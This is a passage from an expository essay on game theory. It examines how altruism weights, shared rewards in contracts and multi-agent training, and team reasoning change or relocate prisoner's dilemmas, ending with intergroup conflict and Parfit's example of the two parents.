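| Both give | 19, 19 | 19 |
| Row keeps, Column gives | 40, 0 | 18 |

Giving is dominant, so both players give, and each ends up a dollar poorer than if both had kept. Tilley chose the payoffs to produce this result, and the loss is small, but his example still refutes the idea that enough altruism always removes the dilemma.

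Altruism rules out the prisoner's dilemma in every game if each player gives equal weight to both incomes and values the other's income exactly as the other does, because the two players then rank all outcomes alike. Tilley calls this remedy "very tenuous". The examples in this section show why no other weight works in every game. Players with α = 0.9 are in a prisoner's dilemma if cooperating costs $95 and gives the other player $100. For any α above 1, some amounts for "give" and "keep" bring the dilemma back.

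Tilley concludes that we can expect plenty of prisoner's dilemmas in the real world, because few people have this exact form of altruism. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from that premise alone, because altruism that fails to remove the dilemma in some games may still remove it in most of the games people play. In the running table, any α above 1/3 makes cooperation dominant, and no amount of altruism does any harm. To estimate how many real situations are prisoner's dilemmas, we would need to compare each situation's threshold with how much the people in it care about each other.

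Tilley also notes that his two players may care only about each other. They could not be in a prisoner's dilemma together, but either could be in one with an outsider.

### How much each player can keep

For contracts and training rewards, the share of its own reward that each player keeps is a more natural measure. Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share that all players can keep while cooperation remains dominant, if each divides the rest equally among the others. With two players, keeping a share *s* corresponds to α = (1 − *s*)/*s*, so α = 1/3 when *s* = 3/4.

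In the running table, a player who keeps three quarters of its reward and receives a quarter of the other's gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whether it cooperates or defects itself. Players are indifferent at this level, so it is a limit, and a real contract should have them keep slightly less. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the level is 3/5.

A game that looks less severe can require more sharing. Willis and colleagues build a version of Chicken with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, in which a selfish player is tempted to defect only against a cooperator. Yet the game's level is 2/3, so its players have to share more than those in the running table. Defecting against a cooperator still gains 1 but reduces the other player's payoff by only 2, so a stake in that payoff is a weaker deterrent.

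Willis and colleagues prove that such a level exists for every social dilemma, but they define a social dilemma as a game in which cooperating raises the group's total whatever the others do. This excludes the game with payoffs of 8, 6, 5 and 0, in which cooperating with a defector lowers the total. They would classify that game as a mixture of a social dilemma and a coordination game. Their definition is reasonable, but it means the proof doesn't cover all the games usually called prisoner's dilemmas.

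With more than two players, it matters who receives the shared reward. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator provides benefits worth 3. In the symmetrical game, the other two players get 1.5 each. In the cyclical game, the whole 3 goes to the next player in a circle.

Suppose first that each player keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and gives half of the rest to each of the other two. Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1, of which it would have kept *s*. It also raises the others' rewards by a total of 3, of which the player receives (1 − *s*)/2. Cooperation is dominant if 3(1 − *s*)/2 ≥ *s*, so *s* can be at most 3/5. The calculation is the same for both games because, with equal sharing, the cooperator gets back the same amount whether the benefit goes to one player or two.

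In the cyclical game, players can keep more of their payoffs if each sends everything it shares to the one player whose action affects it. A cooperator then gets back (1 − *s*) of the 3 it provides, so the condition becomes 3(1 − *s*) ≥ *s*, and each player can keep up to 3/4 of its payoff. Targeting doesn't help in the symmetrical game, where each player benefits from both of the others and has to give both a reason to cooperate.

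The difference grows with the number of players. Under equal exchange, the share each can keep is 3/(*n* + 2), which is 1/4 with ten players and about 3 per cent with a hundred. In the cyclical game with targeted payments, it stays at 3/4. Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which every player affects every other, but near neighbours more than distant ones. Payments to immediate neighbours are enough to remove the dilemma there, and each player can always keep at least 3/7. A large group with mostly local effects may therefore need far less sharing than one would expect from its size.

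Unequal transfers can also solve some coordination problems. In the tax game described earlier, where the total is highest when exactly two of the three players cooperate, equal exchange at *s* = 3/5 makes all three of the best outcomes equilibria but doesn't select one. If the players agree in advance who will defect, a suitable set of transfers makes that outcome dominant. But the players can then keep only 3/11 of their own rewards, and nobody is likely to volunteer to defect, because the defector ends up with about 1.1 while the others get about 3 each.

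These results assume rational players, enforceable agreements and a currency that all players value equally. They also require a known payoff table, so researchers have to estimate the self-interest level of more complicated environments by training agents.

### A weaker test

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed a similar measure with a less demanding test. Each player receives its own payoff plus some multiple of the group's total, and the selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which an outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the running table it is 1/2, which agrees with the threshold of 1/3 derived above because the group's total includes the player's own payoff. A player who adds half the total values its own dollar at $1.50 and the other player's at $0.50, one third as much.

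The two measures differ when mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The game with payoffs of 8, 6, 5 and 0 also has a selfishness level of 1/2, since that much sharing is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In the running table, the same amount of sharing leaves players no reason to defect even if they distrust each other, but in this game two players who expect each other to defect will still both do so.

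Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to have the highest total. They rejected this because it often gives an infinite value, even for games without any conflict. For example, if two players get 1 each when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium with a total of zero, however much they share. Rejecting the requirement makes sense for a measure of conflicting interests, but dominance is the safer test for someone designing a contract or a training reward, who wants to know whether the players will cooperate.

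Apt and Schäfer also find that cooperation in a larger group can require each player to put less weight on each of the others. In their *n*-player prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator bears a cost once and every other player receives the full benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the required weight falls from 1/3 with two players to 1/6 with three and 1/27 with ten. In the symmetrical game of Willis and colleagues, where a fixed benefit of 3 is divided among the others, the required weight stays at 1/3. The effect of group size therefore depends on whether the total benefit of cooperating grows with the group.

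*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) changes what the players share by replacing each payoff with its logarithm. An extra dollar then counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The threshold becomes (log T − log R)/(log R − log S), which has the same form as the first condition above. Logarithms require positive payoffs, so we add 1 to each payoff in the running table, giving 5, 4, 2 and 1. The threshold is then about 0.16, roughly half the original.

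But Xu and colleagues check only that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Applying the second condition to the same logarithms gives a threshold of about 0.76, and between the two thresholds mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The thresholds also depend on how much money the players start with. If we add 10 to every payoff instead of 1, the first threshold rises to about 0.28, although each action still changes every player's payoff by the same number of dollars.

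Apt and Schäfer find that for some games no finite multiple of the group's total is enough, so α must equal 1. One example is a version of the tragedy of the commons in which each player chooses what fraction of a resource to take, and the value of every unit falls as the total taken rises. The group does best when the players take half of the resource between them. At that point, taking slightly more raises a player's own payoff but barely reduces the group's total, so even a small preference for one's own payoff causes some overuse. Two selfish players take 1/3 each, two players with α = 1/2 take 2/7 each, and they take 1/4 each only when α = 1.

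## Does group identification change the payoffs or the reasoning?

Caring, contracts and training rewards all leave the players choosing as individuals, and change what they want or what they receive. Some theorists think that membership of a group can work differently. A person who identifies with a group sees herself as a member of it and the decision as a problem for "us". On one view, this leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, which could mean any of three things:

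- Members' individual payoffs stay the same, and only their reasoning changes.
- The temptation to defect remains for any member who doesn't identify with the group.
- The group's conflict with outsiders continues.

Conflict with outsiders needs a game whose players are groups. The claims about reasoning and temptation can be checked with just two players.

### Reasoning as a team

The claim that group identification changes people's reasoning is based on the theory of team reasoning. Its most developed versions come from the game theorist Michael Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does her part in it.

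Suppose that Row and Column in the running table identify with each other as a pair, and that the pair values each outcome by the players' average payoff. Row then reasons as follows:

1. We can both cooperate, both defect, or do one of each in either order.
2. Our average is 3 if we both cooperate, 2 if only one of us does and 1 if neither does.
3. So we should both cooperate.
4. My part in that is to cooperate, so I should cooperate.

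An individual reasoner would look for the best reply to each of Column's actions, but Row here compares whole combinations of actions. Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team agency and conditional games*, explain that Bacharach first imagined a director who works out the best combination and tells each member what to do. He described team reasoning as "do-it-yourself direction" because each member does the director's calculation herself.

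Gold and Sugden state the conditions under which every member can reason this way. It must be common knowledge that all of them identify with the group, all want to maximize the same group objective, and exactly one combination of actions maximizes it. (A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) A person deciding alone meets these conditions as a team of one. The tax game described earlier doesn't meet them, because its three players do best when any two of them cooperate. Asking what "we" should do gives three equally good answers, so no player learns whether to pay.

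Row seems able to reach conflicting conclusions about the running table, "I should defect" and "We should not both defect". Gold and Sugden reply that the two arguments start from incompatible assumptions about who is choosing. Bacharach compared the game to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Row can switch between these two views of the game but can't reason from both at once.

It may still be unclear why Row should carry out step 4, since Row would earn 1 more by defecting. Bacharach thought that believing "we should both cooperate" entails believing "I should cooperate". Gold (2014) notes in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that not everyone accepts this rule of logic, but that ordinary decision theory has a similar problem with plans over time. A training plan may be best for a runner over the whole year and still require her to get up when she would rather stay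 in bed. This comparison shows only that team reasoning is no worse off than the standard theory, which may be enough, since few people think that the runner's plan gives her no reason to get up.

The claim that only the reasoning changes is therefore nearly right. The dollars stay the same, and so does the ranking Row would use when deciding alone, with 4 above 3 and 1 above 0. But Row now acts on the pair's ranking, which puts mutual cooperation first. Gold and Sugden call the change in who is choosing an agency transformation, and they say it includes a change of payoffs. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma for Row and Column as individuals, but not for the pair if it is a single agent, because it then has four options and no opponent.

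### Why shared payoffs don't select "high"

Team reasoning theorists use Hi-Lo, the game mentioned earlier in which the players' interests never conflict, to explain why they don't just give the pair's payoffs to two individuals. That might seem simpler if Row ends up acting on those payoffs anyway. In Hi-Lo, each player gets 2 if both say "high", 1 if both say "low" and nothing if they differ.

A player who thinks her partner will say "high" with probability *p* expects 2*p* from saying "high" and 1 − *p* from saying "low", so she should say "high" if *p* is above 1/3. But she needs a reason to believe even that. Her partner faces the same choice and will say "high" only if he expects her to. Each can justify "high" only by assuming that the other has already justified it, and they could justify "low" in the same way.

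Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject several ways out of this circle. A player with no information can't justify "high" by treating her partner's two choices as equally likely, which would make "high" worth 1 and "low" worth 1/2. Her partner could do the same calculation and would then certainly say "high", so the choices wouldn't be equally likely. It also doesn't help that the better outcome stands out, because that gives a player a reason to do her part in it only if she expects her partner to do his.

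These objections apply to perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational. Real people may assume that a partner chooses at random, and Gold and Colman acknowledge that psychological models built on this assumption also predict "high". So even though nearly everyone says "high", this doesn't prove that people reason as a team. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain such an easy choice by imperfect rationality, but that is a criticism of the standard theory of rationality, not evidence about how people think.

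Adding concern for others doesn't help an individual reasoner here. If each player gives the other's payoff a sharing weight of α, matching on "high" is worth 2 + 2α and matching on "low" is worth 1 + α. Every payoff grows by the same factor, so the players' problem is unchanged. A dislike of inequality changes nothing, because the two players always get the same amount. Wanting to repay kindness and punish unkindness doesn't help either. When both say "low", each is doing the best they can for the other, given what the other has said, so neither has unkindness to punish.

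A team reasoner sees that "we" do best if both say "high", and so says "high". Bacharach's example from football is the offside trap, in which all the defenders run forward together to leave the attackers offside. The trap fails if some stay back, so a defender who waits for evidence about the others will be too late. Hofmeyr and Ross prefer the term "team agency", because people often act for a group without deliberating about it. If they are right, identifying with a group can change how people act without changing their conscious reasoning.

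Bacharach and Gold conclude that changing the payoffs can't replace changing the agent. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 6, 5 and 0 supports this conclusion. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when two individuals fully share their payoffs, so they have no conclusive reason to cooperate, but two team reasoners do.

The running table doesn't support the conclusion, because full sharing already makes cooperation dominant there. Row can work this out without thinking of the pair as an agent. The players need to think of the pair as an agent only when full sharing leaves them with a coordination problem.

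Even then, a conversation may be enough, and full sharing can make it informative. Gold and Colman describe an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about the earlier game, in which two cooperators get 9 each, two defectors get 7 each and a lone defector gets 8. A player who intends to defect still wants the other to cooperate, because this earns 8 instead of 7. Players would therefore promise to cooperate whether or not they meant it, so the promise carries no information. But if both players maximize the sum of their payoffs, a player who intends to defect wants the other to defect too, because the sum is then 14 instead of 8. That player has no reason to promise cooperation, so such a promise becomes believable.

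### When a partner may not identify

So far, the players have known that they both identify with the pair. Bacharach thought players in a prisoner's dilemma would often lack this knowledge. In his theory, whether a player identifies with the pair depends on framing, the concepts she uses to think about her situation. If she compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, she may see a problem she shares with her partner. If she notices instead that her partner could double-cross her, she may see him as an opponent.

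Bacharach therefore let each player identify with probability ω, independently of the other. Players who don't identify think as individuals and defect. In the version Gold and Sugden present, those who do identify know ω and follow the plan that is best for the group on average, given that some players won't carry it out.

Suppose the plan in the running table is to cooperate. Both players carry it out with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The expected average payoff is

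3ω² + 2 × 2ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)² = 1 + 2ω.

If the plan is to defect, the average is 1. Even a lone cooperator raises it to 2, so cooperating is better for the pair whenever ω is above zero.

A lone cooperator can also make the group worse off. Set the group's value of mutual cooperation at 1, of mutual defection at 0 and of lone cooperation at *u*, which is now negative. The plan to cooperate has an expected value of ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)*u*. This is at least 0, the value of defecting, when

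ω ≥ 2*u*/(2*u* − 1),

which is the threshold that Gold gives. In the game with payoffs of 8, 6, 5 and 0, the averages are 6, 5 and 4, so *u* = −1 and the threshold is 2/3. At ω = 0.8, the plan to cooperate gives an average of 5.32, which beats the 5 from defecting. At ω = 0.5, it gives only 4.75.

The threshold also depends on what the group values. Gold stresses that team reasoning doesn't require groups to maximise the average payoff. Bacharach expected groups to favour any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none, and to care about fairness, but he left the rest open. If the pair in the running table judges each outcome by the lower payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1 and lone cooperation 0. Then *u* is −1/2 and the threshold is 1/2, whereas a pair that cared about the average would cooperate at any ω.

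The calculation oddly includes cases in which the player herself doesn't identify, although anyone using it already does. At ω = 0.6 in the game with payoffs of 8, 6, 5 and 0, the plan to cooperate has an expected value of 4.88, less than the 5 from defecting, so Bacharach's team reasoners defect. But a player who takes into account that she identifies should expect 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 if identifying players cooperate, and 5 if they defect. Her threshold for cooperating is 1/2 instead of 2/3. Bacharach's threshold is right for a plan that the group makes before anyone knows who will identify, but it's less clear that members should stick to this plan once they know that they identify.

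At ω = 0.4, both calculations favour defecting, but two individuals who each want to maximize the average could still end up cooperating. Suppose one of them believes that her partner has this goal with probability 0.4 and will cooperate if so. She expects an average of 4.8 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so she cooperates, though the average would be 5 if they both defected. Gold cites Bacharach's general proof that the best team plan is always an equilibrium among individuals who share the team's goal, though these individuals can also have worse equilibria. Team reasoners avoid the worse ones because they compare whole plans, so in this case they defect.

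In the running table, players who identify cooperate and earn 3ω on average, while players who don't identify earn 1 + 3ω. With ω = 1/2, these averages are 1.5 and 2.5. A player earns 1 more by not identifying, however many others do. The claim that temptation remains for non-members is therefore true in this model, and the temptation is as large as in the original game.

Identification still raises everyone's earnings if it is common enough. When ω is above 1/3, even cooperators earn more than the 1 they would get if nobody identified. Below 1/3, they earn less than 1, while their cooperation raises the earnings of players who exploit them.

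### Sugden's demand for assurance

Bacharach accepted that team reasoners would sometimes lose out to defectors. He thought identification could even explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause. Sugden disagrees, because he thinks the purpose of team reasoning is mutual benefit. Gold and Colman report that in his later work he requires each member to do better than they could guarantee without relying on anyone else. In the running table that amount is 1, which a player can always get by defecting. A lone cooperator gets 0, so Sugden wouldn't let the pair prefer lone cooperation to mutual defection, even though the average payoff is higher with lone cooperation.

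Sugden also requires assurance: team reasoners do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will act on the same kind of reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early has committed itself but doesn't have to do anything until enough others join. Assurance can come from public promises or from experience. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask, each of them has some evidence that the others think of this as something "we" do.

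In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't remove the temptation to defect. If Row is assured that Column will cooperate, Row no longer has to fear being exploited, but can still gain by exploiting Column. In Sugden's theory, Row's own decision to endorse team reasoning keeps Row from defecting. Gold notes that a person could have full assurance and still decline to endorse team reasoning.

On both theories, a member who doesn't identify with the group is still tempted to defect, but the theories differ in how the other members respond. Bacharach's team reasoners keep cooperating with someone who may defect, provided that the group gains enough on average, while Sugden's stop cooperating. Sugden's theory seems closer to how people treat colleagues who don't do their share. But it has become less useful for explaining Hi-Lo, because he now counts a convention as team reasoning if it benefits everyone,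 even when a better one is available. Both players saying "low" can therefore count, and Gold and Colman set his latest version aside because it no longer singles out "high".

### Is the group's payoff just another payoff?

Binmore holds that every motive belongs in the payoffs, so if Row cares about what is best for the pair, the payoff table should already include that concern. Gold and Sugden accept his account of payoffs for players who see themselves as individuals, but they reject his assumption that only individuals can be agents. Hi-Lo is their best evidence, because the usual kinds of concern for others don't select "high".

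But a less usual kind does. Suppose that each player values an outcome by the best group result that her own action could have been part of, whatever the other player actually did. A player who says "high" could have been part of a result worth 2, and a player who says "low" could at best have been part of a result worth 1. Row's payoffs in Hi-Lo are then:

| | Column says "high" | Column says "low" |
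|---|---|---|
| Row says "high" | 2 | 2 |
| Row says "low" | 1 | 1 |

Saying "high" is now dominant, and Row can work this out by reasoning as an ordinary individual. The same method works in the running table. A cooperator could have been part of an average of 3, and a defector could have been part of an average of at most 2, so cooperation is dominant. In general, if exactly one combination is best for the group, only the actions in it can earn a player the top value. In such games, a change of payoffs can therefore reproduce the choices of players who know that they are all team reasoners.

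Defenders of team reasoning can object that these payoffs are strange. If the players say different things, they both get nothing, yet Row is more satisfied after saying "high" than after saying "low", because of a success that didn't happen. The objection isn't decisive, because people do care about how a result came about, for example when they have broken a promise, and many would rather have done their part in a failed joint effort than have caused it to fail.

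A stronger reply is that someone has to rank the combinations by how good they are for the group before assigning the transformed payoffs, and that ranking is most of what a team reasoner does. The transformed payoffs also leave out the chance that the other player doesn't identify with the group. In the game with payoffs of 8, 6, 5 and 0, they always make cooperating the better choice, because an average of 6 is better than 5, but Bacharach's team reasoners defect if ω, the probability that a player identifies, is below 2/3. A theorist could design other payoffs for that case, but would again have to work out first what the group should do.

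The two approaches can often predict the same choices, so we can't tell from those choices alone whether group identification has changed what a person wants or how they reason. The difference matters to someone who wants to increase cooperation because, as Gold points out, the theories imply different policies, such as changing what people expect of each other, strengthening their identification with the group or making their intentions easier to see. She also thinks people probably have several of these motives and act on different ones in different situations.

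### What makes people identify

If ω matters so much, we need to know what determines it. Bacharach hypothesized that the game itself can prompt players to identify as a group when individual reasoning could leave them with an outcome that both like less than another they could produce together. Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma both have this property, but in the prisoner's dilemma the fear of being double-crossed discourages identification.

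Hindriks (2012), in *Team reasoning and group identification*, argues that research in social psychology contradicts the hypothesis that people identify with a group because they perceive a conflict between individual and collective interests. On his reading, they identify with it when a social category they belong to becomes salient. He would also amend Sugden's theory to say that members trust each other because it is common knowledge that they belong to the same group, not because they have seen each other cooperate.

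This criticism does not affect the steps of team reasoning, and Bacharach did allow for causes of identification other than the payoffs. But if Hindriks is right, we can learn little about ω from the payoff table. The same two people could play the same game as team-mates one day and as strangers the next, depending on which category they had in mind. Also, a category that unites some people usually excludes others, whereas the structure of a game includes everyone who plays it.

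### Can it be rational to join a team?

Bacharach and Sugden agree that practical rationality, meaning the choice of effective means to one's goals, doesn't determine which group a person should identify with. Bacharach thought of identification as a psychological process that people don't control. Sugden thinks that people can choose it, but that no standard of rationality requires them to. The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to cover this choice too. She thought that people should work out which possible unit of agency would be best in the circumstances and help to bring it about. She argued that an individual can recognize that a group she belongs to could achieve results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone.

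Gold and Colman doubt that this works, because "best" has to be defined. If the individual's own goals define it, Hurley needs to explain why they should take priority over the group's. Judged by those individual goals, joining a team can also be as bad a choice as cooperating. In the running table, Row would like Column to join a team, but if Row's joining has no effect on Column, it only commits Row to cooperating, which lowers Row's payoff by 1 whatever Column does.

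Hurley could instead judge the possible units from a point of view that belongs to no particular agent. Utilitarianism offers one, and the philosopher Donald Regan used it to argue that people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences overall. But utilitarianism is a moral theory, and Gold and Colman say it doesn't explain why a rational person must adopt moral goals. They doubt anyone will find an argument that does, and mention that David Gauthier, who has long argued that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is rational, admits he doesn't have one. They do think morality could give people good reasons to identify with a group.

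Hurley's suggestion is more promising when joining does affect what the other player does. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that people form a group by openly committing to it. Row gets 3 by committing and 1 by refusing if Column will commit only when Row does and both keep their commitments. This gives Row a selfish reason to join, as with the contracts described earlier. But once Column has committed, Row would get 4 by going back to individual reasoning and defecting. Joining solves Row's problem only if Row can't easily stop identifying with the group, or if the commitment creates an obligation, as Gilbert argues it does, and Row is willing to honour it.

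## When the dilemma reappears between groups

The remaining claim is that group identification leaves the group's conflict with outsiders in place. Whether it does depends on how an action affects the person who takes it, that person's group and everyone else.

Suppose an action costs the agent who takes it *c*. It brings that agent a benefit of *p*, and it brings the agent's whole group a total benefit of *w*, which includes *p*. Its spillover, the total effect on everyone outside the group, is *e*, which can be negative. All the agents are in the same position, the groups are equally large, and the effects of different actions simply add up. Then:

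- A selfish agent acts if *p* > *c*.
- An agent that fully shares payoffs with its group acts if *w* > *c*.
- Acting is best for all the agents together if *w* + *e* > *c*.

None of these tests depends on what anyone else does, so each agent always has a dominant choice, either to act or not to act. Each agent gets *w* + *e* − *c* if everyone acts and 0 if nobody does. So when acting is best for the total payoff, every agent also prefers everyone acting to nobody acting.

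If *c* > *p*, selfish agents don't act, and sharing within groups can do one of three things:

| Condition | Group-sharing agents | Best for all | Effect of sharing within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* > *c* and *w* + *e* > *c* | Act | Act | Removes the dilemma |
| *w* + *e* > *c* > *w* | Don't act | Act | Moves the dilemma to the boundary |
| *w* > *c* > *w* + *e* | Act | Don't act | Creates a dilemma between groups |

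The conditions also cover tempting but harmful actions such as overfishing, if we treat holding back as the action and the forgone catch as its cost. *Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002) classifies "team games" similarly, by whether the same choice is rational for the individual, the group and the whole collective.

### Three groups of four or two groups of six

Suppose each of twelve agents can pay 10 to give every agent, including itself, a benefit of 2. A selfish agent would get back only 2 of the 10 it paid, so it doesn't contribute. If all twelve contribute, each receives 24 and pays 10, for a net gain of 14.

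Now divide the agents into three groups of four whose members fully share their payoffs. A contribution brings the contributor's group 8 and outsiders 16. Since 8 is less than 10, group-sharing agents don't contribute either. The totals for each group are:

| | Each contributing group | Each defecting group |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups contribute | 56 | – |
| Two contribute | 24 | 64 |
| One contributes | −8 | 32 |
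| None contributes | – | 0 |

A group gets 8 more by defecting, whatever the other two groups do. All three therefore defect and each gets 0, though each would have got 56 if all had contributed. The members of each group agree about what their group should do, so the only prisoner's dilemma left is between the groups.

Moving the dilemma has not raised the agents' payoffs, since twelve selfish agents would also have ended up with 0. The only improvement is that three parties now need to agree instead of twelve, which may be easier.

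With two groups of six, a contribution brings the contributor's group 12, which is more than it costs. Every agent therefore contributes and ends up with 14, even though nobody gives any weight to the other group's payoffs. Members don't need to care about everyone, as long as their own group receives enough of the benefit to cover the cost.

The number of outsiders matters only if they reduce what the group itself receives. In this example they don't, so a group needs more than five members for its members to contribute, however many outsiders there are. With 1,200 agents in groups of six, everyone would still contribute. But if each contribution produced a fixed benefit of 24 that all agents divided equally, a group would need more than 5/12 of the population, and twenty-four agents in four groups of six would be back in a dilemma between groups.

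If the groups are unequal, the larger one may contribute while the smaller one doesn't. Suppose two of the three groups of four merge. Contributing now brings the merged group 16 for every 10 it spends, so its eight members contribute and get 6 each. The other four still don't contribute and get 16 each. The eight gain by merging, because they would otherwise get nothing, but the four who stay out gain more. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because contributing is now the merged group's best choice. But the twelve agents get 112 in total, instead of the 168 they would get if all contributed.

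### When sharing creates the dilemma

If the action instead costs 10, gives each of the four group members 4, and takes 3 from each of the eight outsiders, a selfish agent would give up 10 to gain 4. Selfish agents therefore don't take the action, and all end up with 0.

Group-sharing agents weigh a benefit of 16 to their group against the cost of 10, so they act. If only one group acts, its members gain 6 each. But all three groups have the same reason to act, and when they all do, each agent receives 16 from its own group, loses 24 from the other groups' actions and bears the cost of 10, for a total of −18. A group that held back while the others acted would do worse, at −24 per member. This is a prisoner's dilemma between groups in which cooperating means doing nothing, and it exists only because the members of each group care about one another.

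Psychologists have studied games of this kind since the early 1990s under the name "intergroup prisoner's dilemma". Goren and Bornstein's *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* describes it as a two-person prisoner's dilemma played by two teams. Contributing is the best strategy for each team, but the two teams together do best if nobody contributes. In the version used in Weisel and Zultan's *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, two groups of three play, and everyone starts with 140 units of experimental money. A contribution costs the contributor 50, gives 30 to each member of the contributor's group, including the contributor, and takes 30 from each member of the other group. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 140. If everyone does, each ends up with 90. If all the members of only one group contribute, they each get 180 and the other group's members each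 get 50.

Weisel and Zultan compare this with a game that has the same costs and the same benefits within the group, but no effect on outsiders. In this second game, sharing within groups solves the problem, because each group receives 90 for every 50 it spends and nobody is harmed. Someone who knew only how contributions affected one group couldn't tell which game it was playing. Group loyalty leads to the same behaviour in both games, and whether that behaviour is good for everyone depends only on how it affects outsiders.

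In a third game, contributions by one group, the attackers, harm the other group, whose own contributions affect only its own members. If members share fully within each group, everyone contributes, leaving the attackers with 180 each and the victims with 90. The attackers' contributions reduce the total, since each costs 50 and only transfers 90 from the victims to the attackers. But the groups are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the attackers prefer this result to the 140 they would each have if nobody contributed. Sharing within groups can therefore harm outsiders without creating a dilemma between groups, and the victims can then offer only a payment in return for restraint.

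### Agents that care about themselves, their group and everyone

The agents discussed so far care either only about themselves or equally about everyone in their group. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) models agents with mixed motives. Each agent's reward is a weighted average of its own payoff, the average payoff in its team and the average payoff in the whole population. The paper calls these weights the agent's "credo".

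Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the weights on own payoff, group average and population average. In the example where a contribution costs 10 and gives everyone 2, a contribution by a member of a group of four has these effects:

- It lowers the contributor's own payoff by 8.
- It lowers the group's average by 1/2, since the four members gain 8 in total and one of them pays 10.
- It raises the population's average by 7/6, since the twelve agents gain 24 in total and one of them pays 10.

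The agent contributes if −8*x* − *y*/2 + 7*z*/6 is above zero. Because the weights sum to 1, this simplifies to

*z* > 0.3 + 4.5*x*.

An agent that gives no weight to its own payoff, apart from its share in the averages, will contribute if it puts slightly more than 0.3 on the population, even if the rest goes to its own group. If it puts 0.1 on its own payoff, the weight on the population has to exceed 0.75. If it puts more than about 0.127 there, it won't contribute even if all the remaining weight goes to the population. Self-interest has such a large effect because the agent bears the whole cost, while the benefit to the population is averaged over twelve people.

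In the example where acting harms outsiders, self-interest has the opposite effect. Acting lowers the agent's own payoff by 6, raises the group's average by 1.5 and lowers the population's average by 1.5. The agent refrains if

*z* > 0.5 − 2.5*x*.

An agent that puts no weight on its own payoff must put a weight of more than 0.5 on the population's average to leave outsiders alone. If it puts 0.1 on its own payoff, that threshold falls to 0.25, and if it puts more than 0.2 on its own payoff, it leaves outsiders alone even with no weight on the population's average. Making agents less selfish can therefore help or harm outsiders, depending on the spillover. Moving weight from the agent's own payoff to either average makes the better action more attractive in the first example but less attractive in the second, where acting lowers the agent's own payoff by 6 and the population's average by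 only 1.5. Moving weight from the group's average to the population's average makes the better action more attractive in both examples.

### Rival groups that reason as teams

Nothing changes in these examples if the members of each group reason as a team instead of sharing payoffs. If *k* members act, the group's total changes by *k*(*w* − *c*), whatever the outsiders do. As with full sharing, the group does best if every member acts when *w* > *c* and if none does when *w* < *c*. The best combination is also unique, so each member knows what to do, as Gold and Sugden's theory requires.

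Team reasoning therefore doesn't end a dilemma between groups if "we" means one of the groups. Members of a group of four would ask "What should we do?" and correctly answer that none of them should contribute. If "we" meant all twelve people, they would answer that everyone should contribute. A shared identity could lead them to think of all twelve as "we", but if Hindriks is right that people identify with whichever category is salient, the payoff structure won't create that identity.

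Identification therefore leaves the conflict with outsiders in place for groups of four but not for groups of six. In the example with harmful spillover, it even creates a conflict that selfish agents wouldn't have had.

Payoff sharing and team reasoning can lead to different behavior when the effects of actions don't simply add up. Suppose four members of a group can raid other groups, but the raid succeeds only if all four take part. Each loses 10 by taking part and gains 16 if the raid succeeds. An individual who fully shares payoffs with the others will join if the other three do, but not if they all stay out, so the group may never attack. Team reasoners compare the plans, see that the raid would leave each of them 6 better off, and carry it out. Team reasoning helps the raiders coordinate, as it helped the players in the earlier coordination games, but here the gains come at the expense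 of the groups they raid.

### Parfit's parents

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) used dilemmas of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* to criticise ordinary morality. Most people think they should give priority to certain others, such as their children, friends, clients or fellow citizens. Parfit describes two parents who can't communicate. Each can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm.

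Let the lesser harm be 4 and the greater harm 5. Each child suffers 5 if both parents save their own child, and 4 if both save the other's. Saving their own child spares that child 4 whatever the other parent does, so parents who put their own children first will both do this, and both children will suffer more than they had to. In the terms used above, when a parent saves the other's child, their own family loses 4 and gains nothing, and the spillover is 5. Saving the other's child is therefore best for the two families together, but not for the parent's own family.

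Neither parent is selfish here. Parfit says the problem comes from giving priority: "It makes no difference whether this is given to oneself or others." He adds that the parents may care about who provides a benefit as well as how much their child receives. If each wants to be the one who helps their own child, and can either help that child a little or enable the other parent to help theirs more, they can face the same problem.

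Parfit thinks dilemmas between just two parents are unlikely, but versions with many people are common. A fisherman who catches more can feed his own children better, but if all the fishermen do this, the stocks decline and all their children eat worse. Similarly, governments that each put their own citizens first can leave all their citizens worse off.

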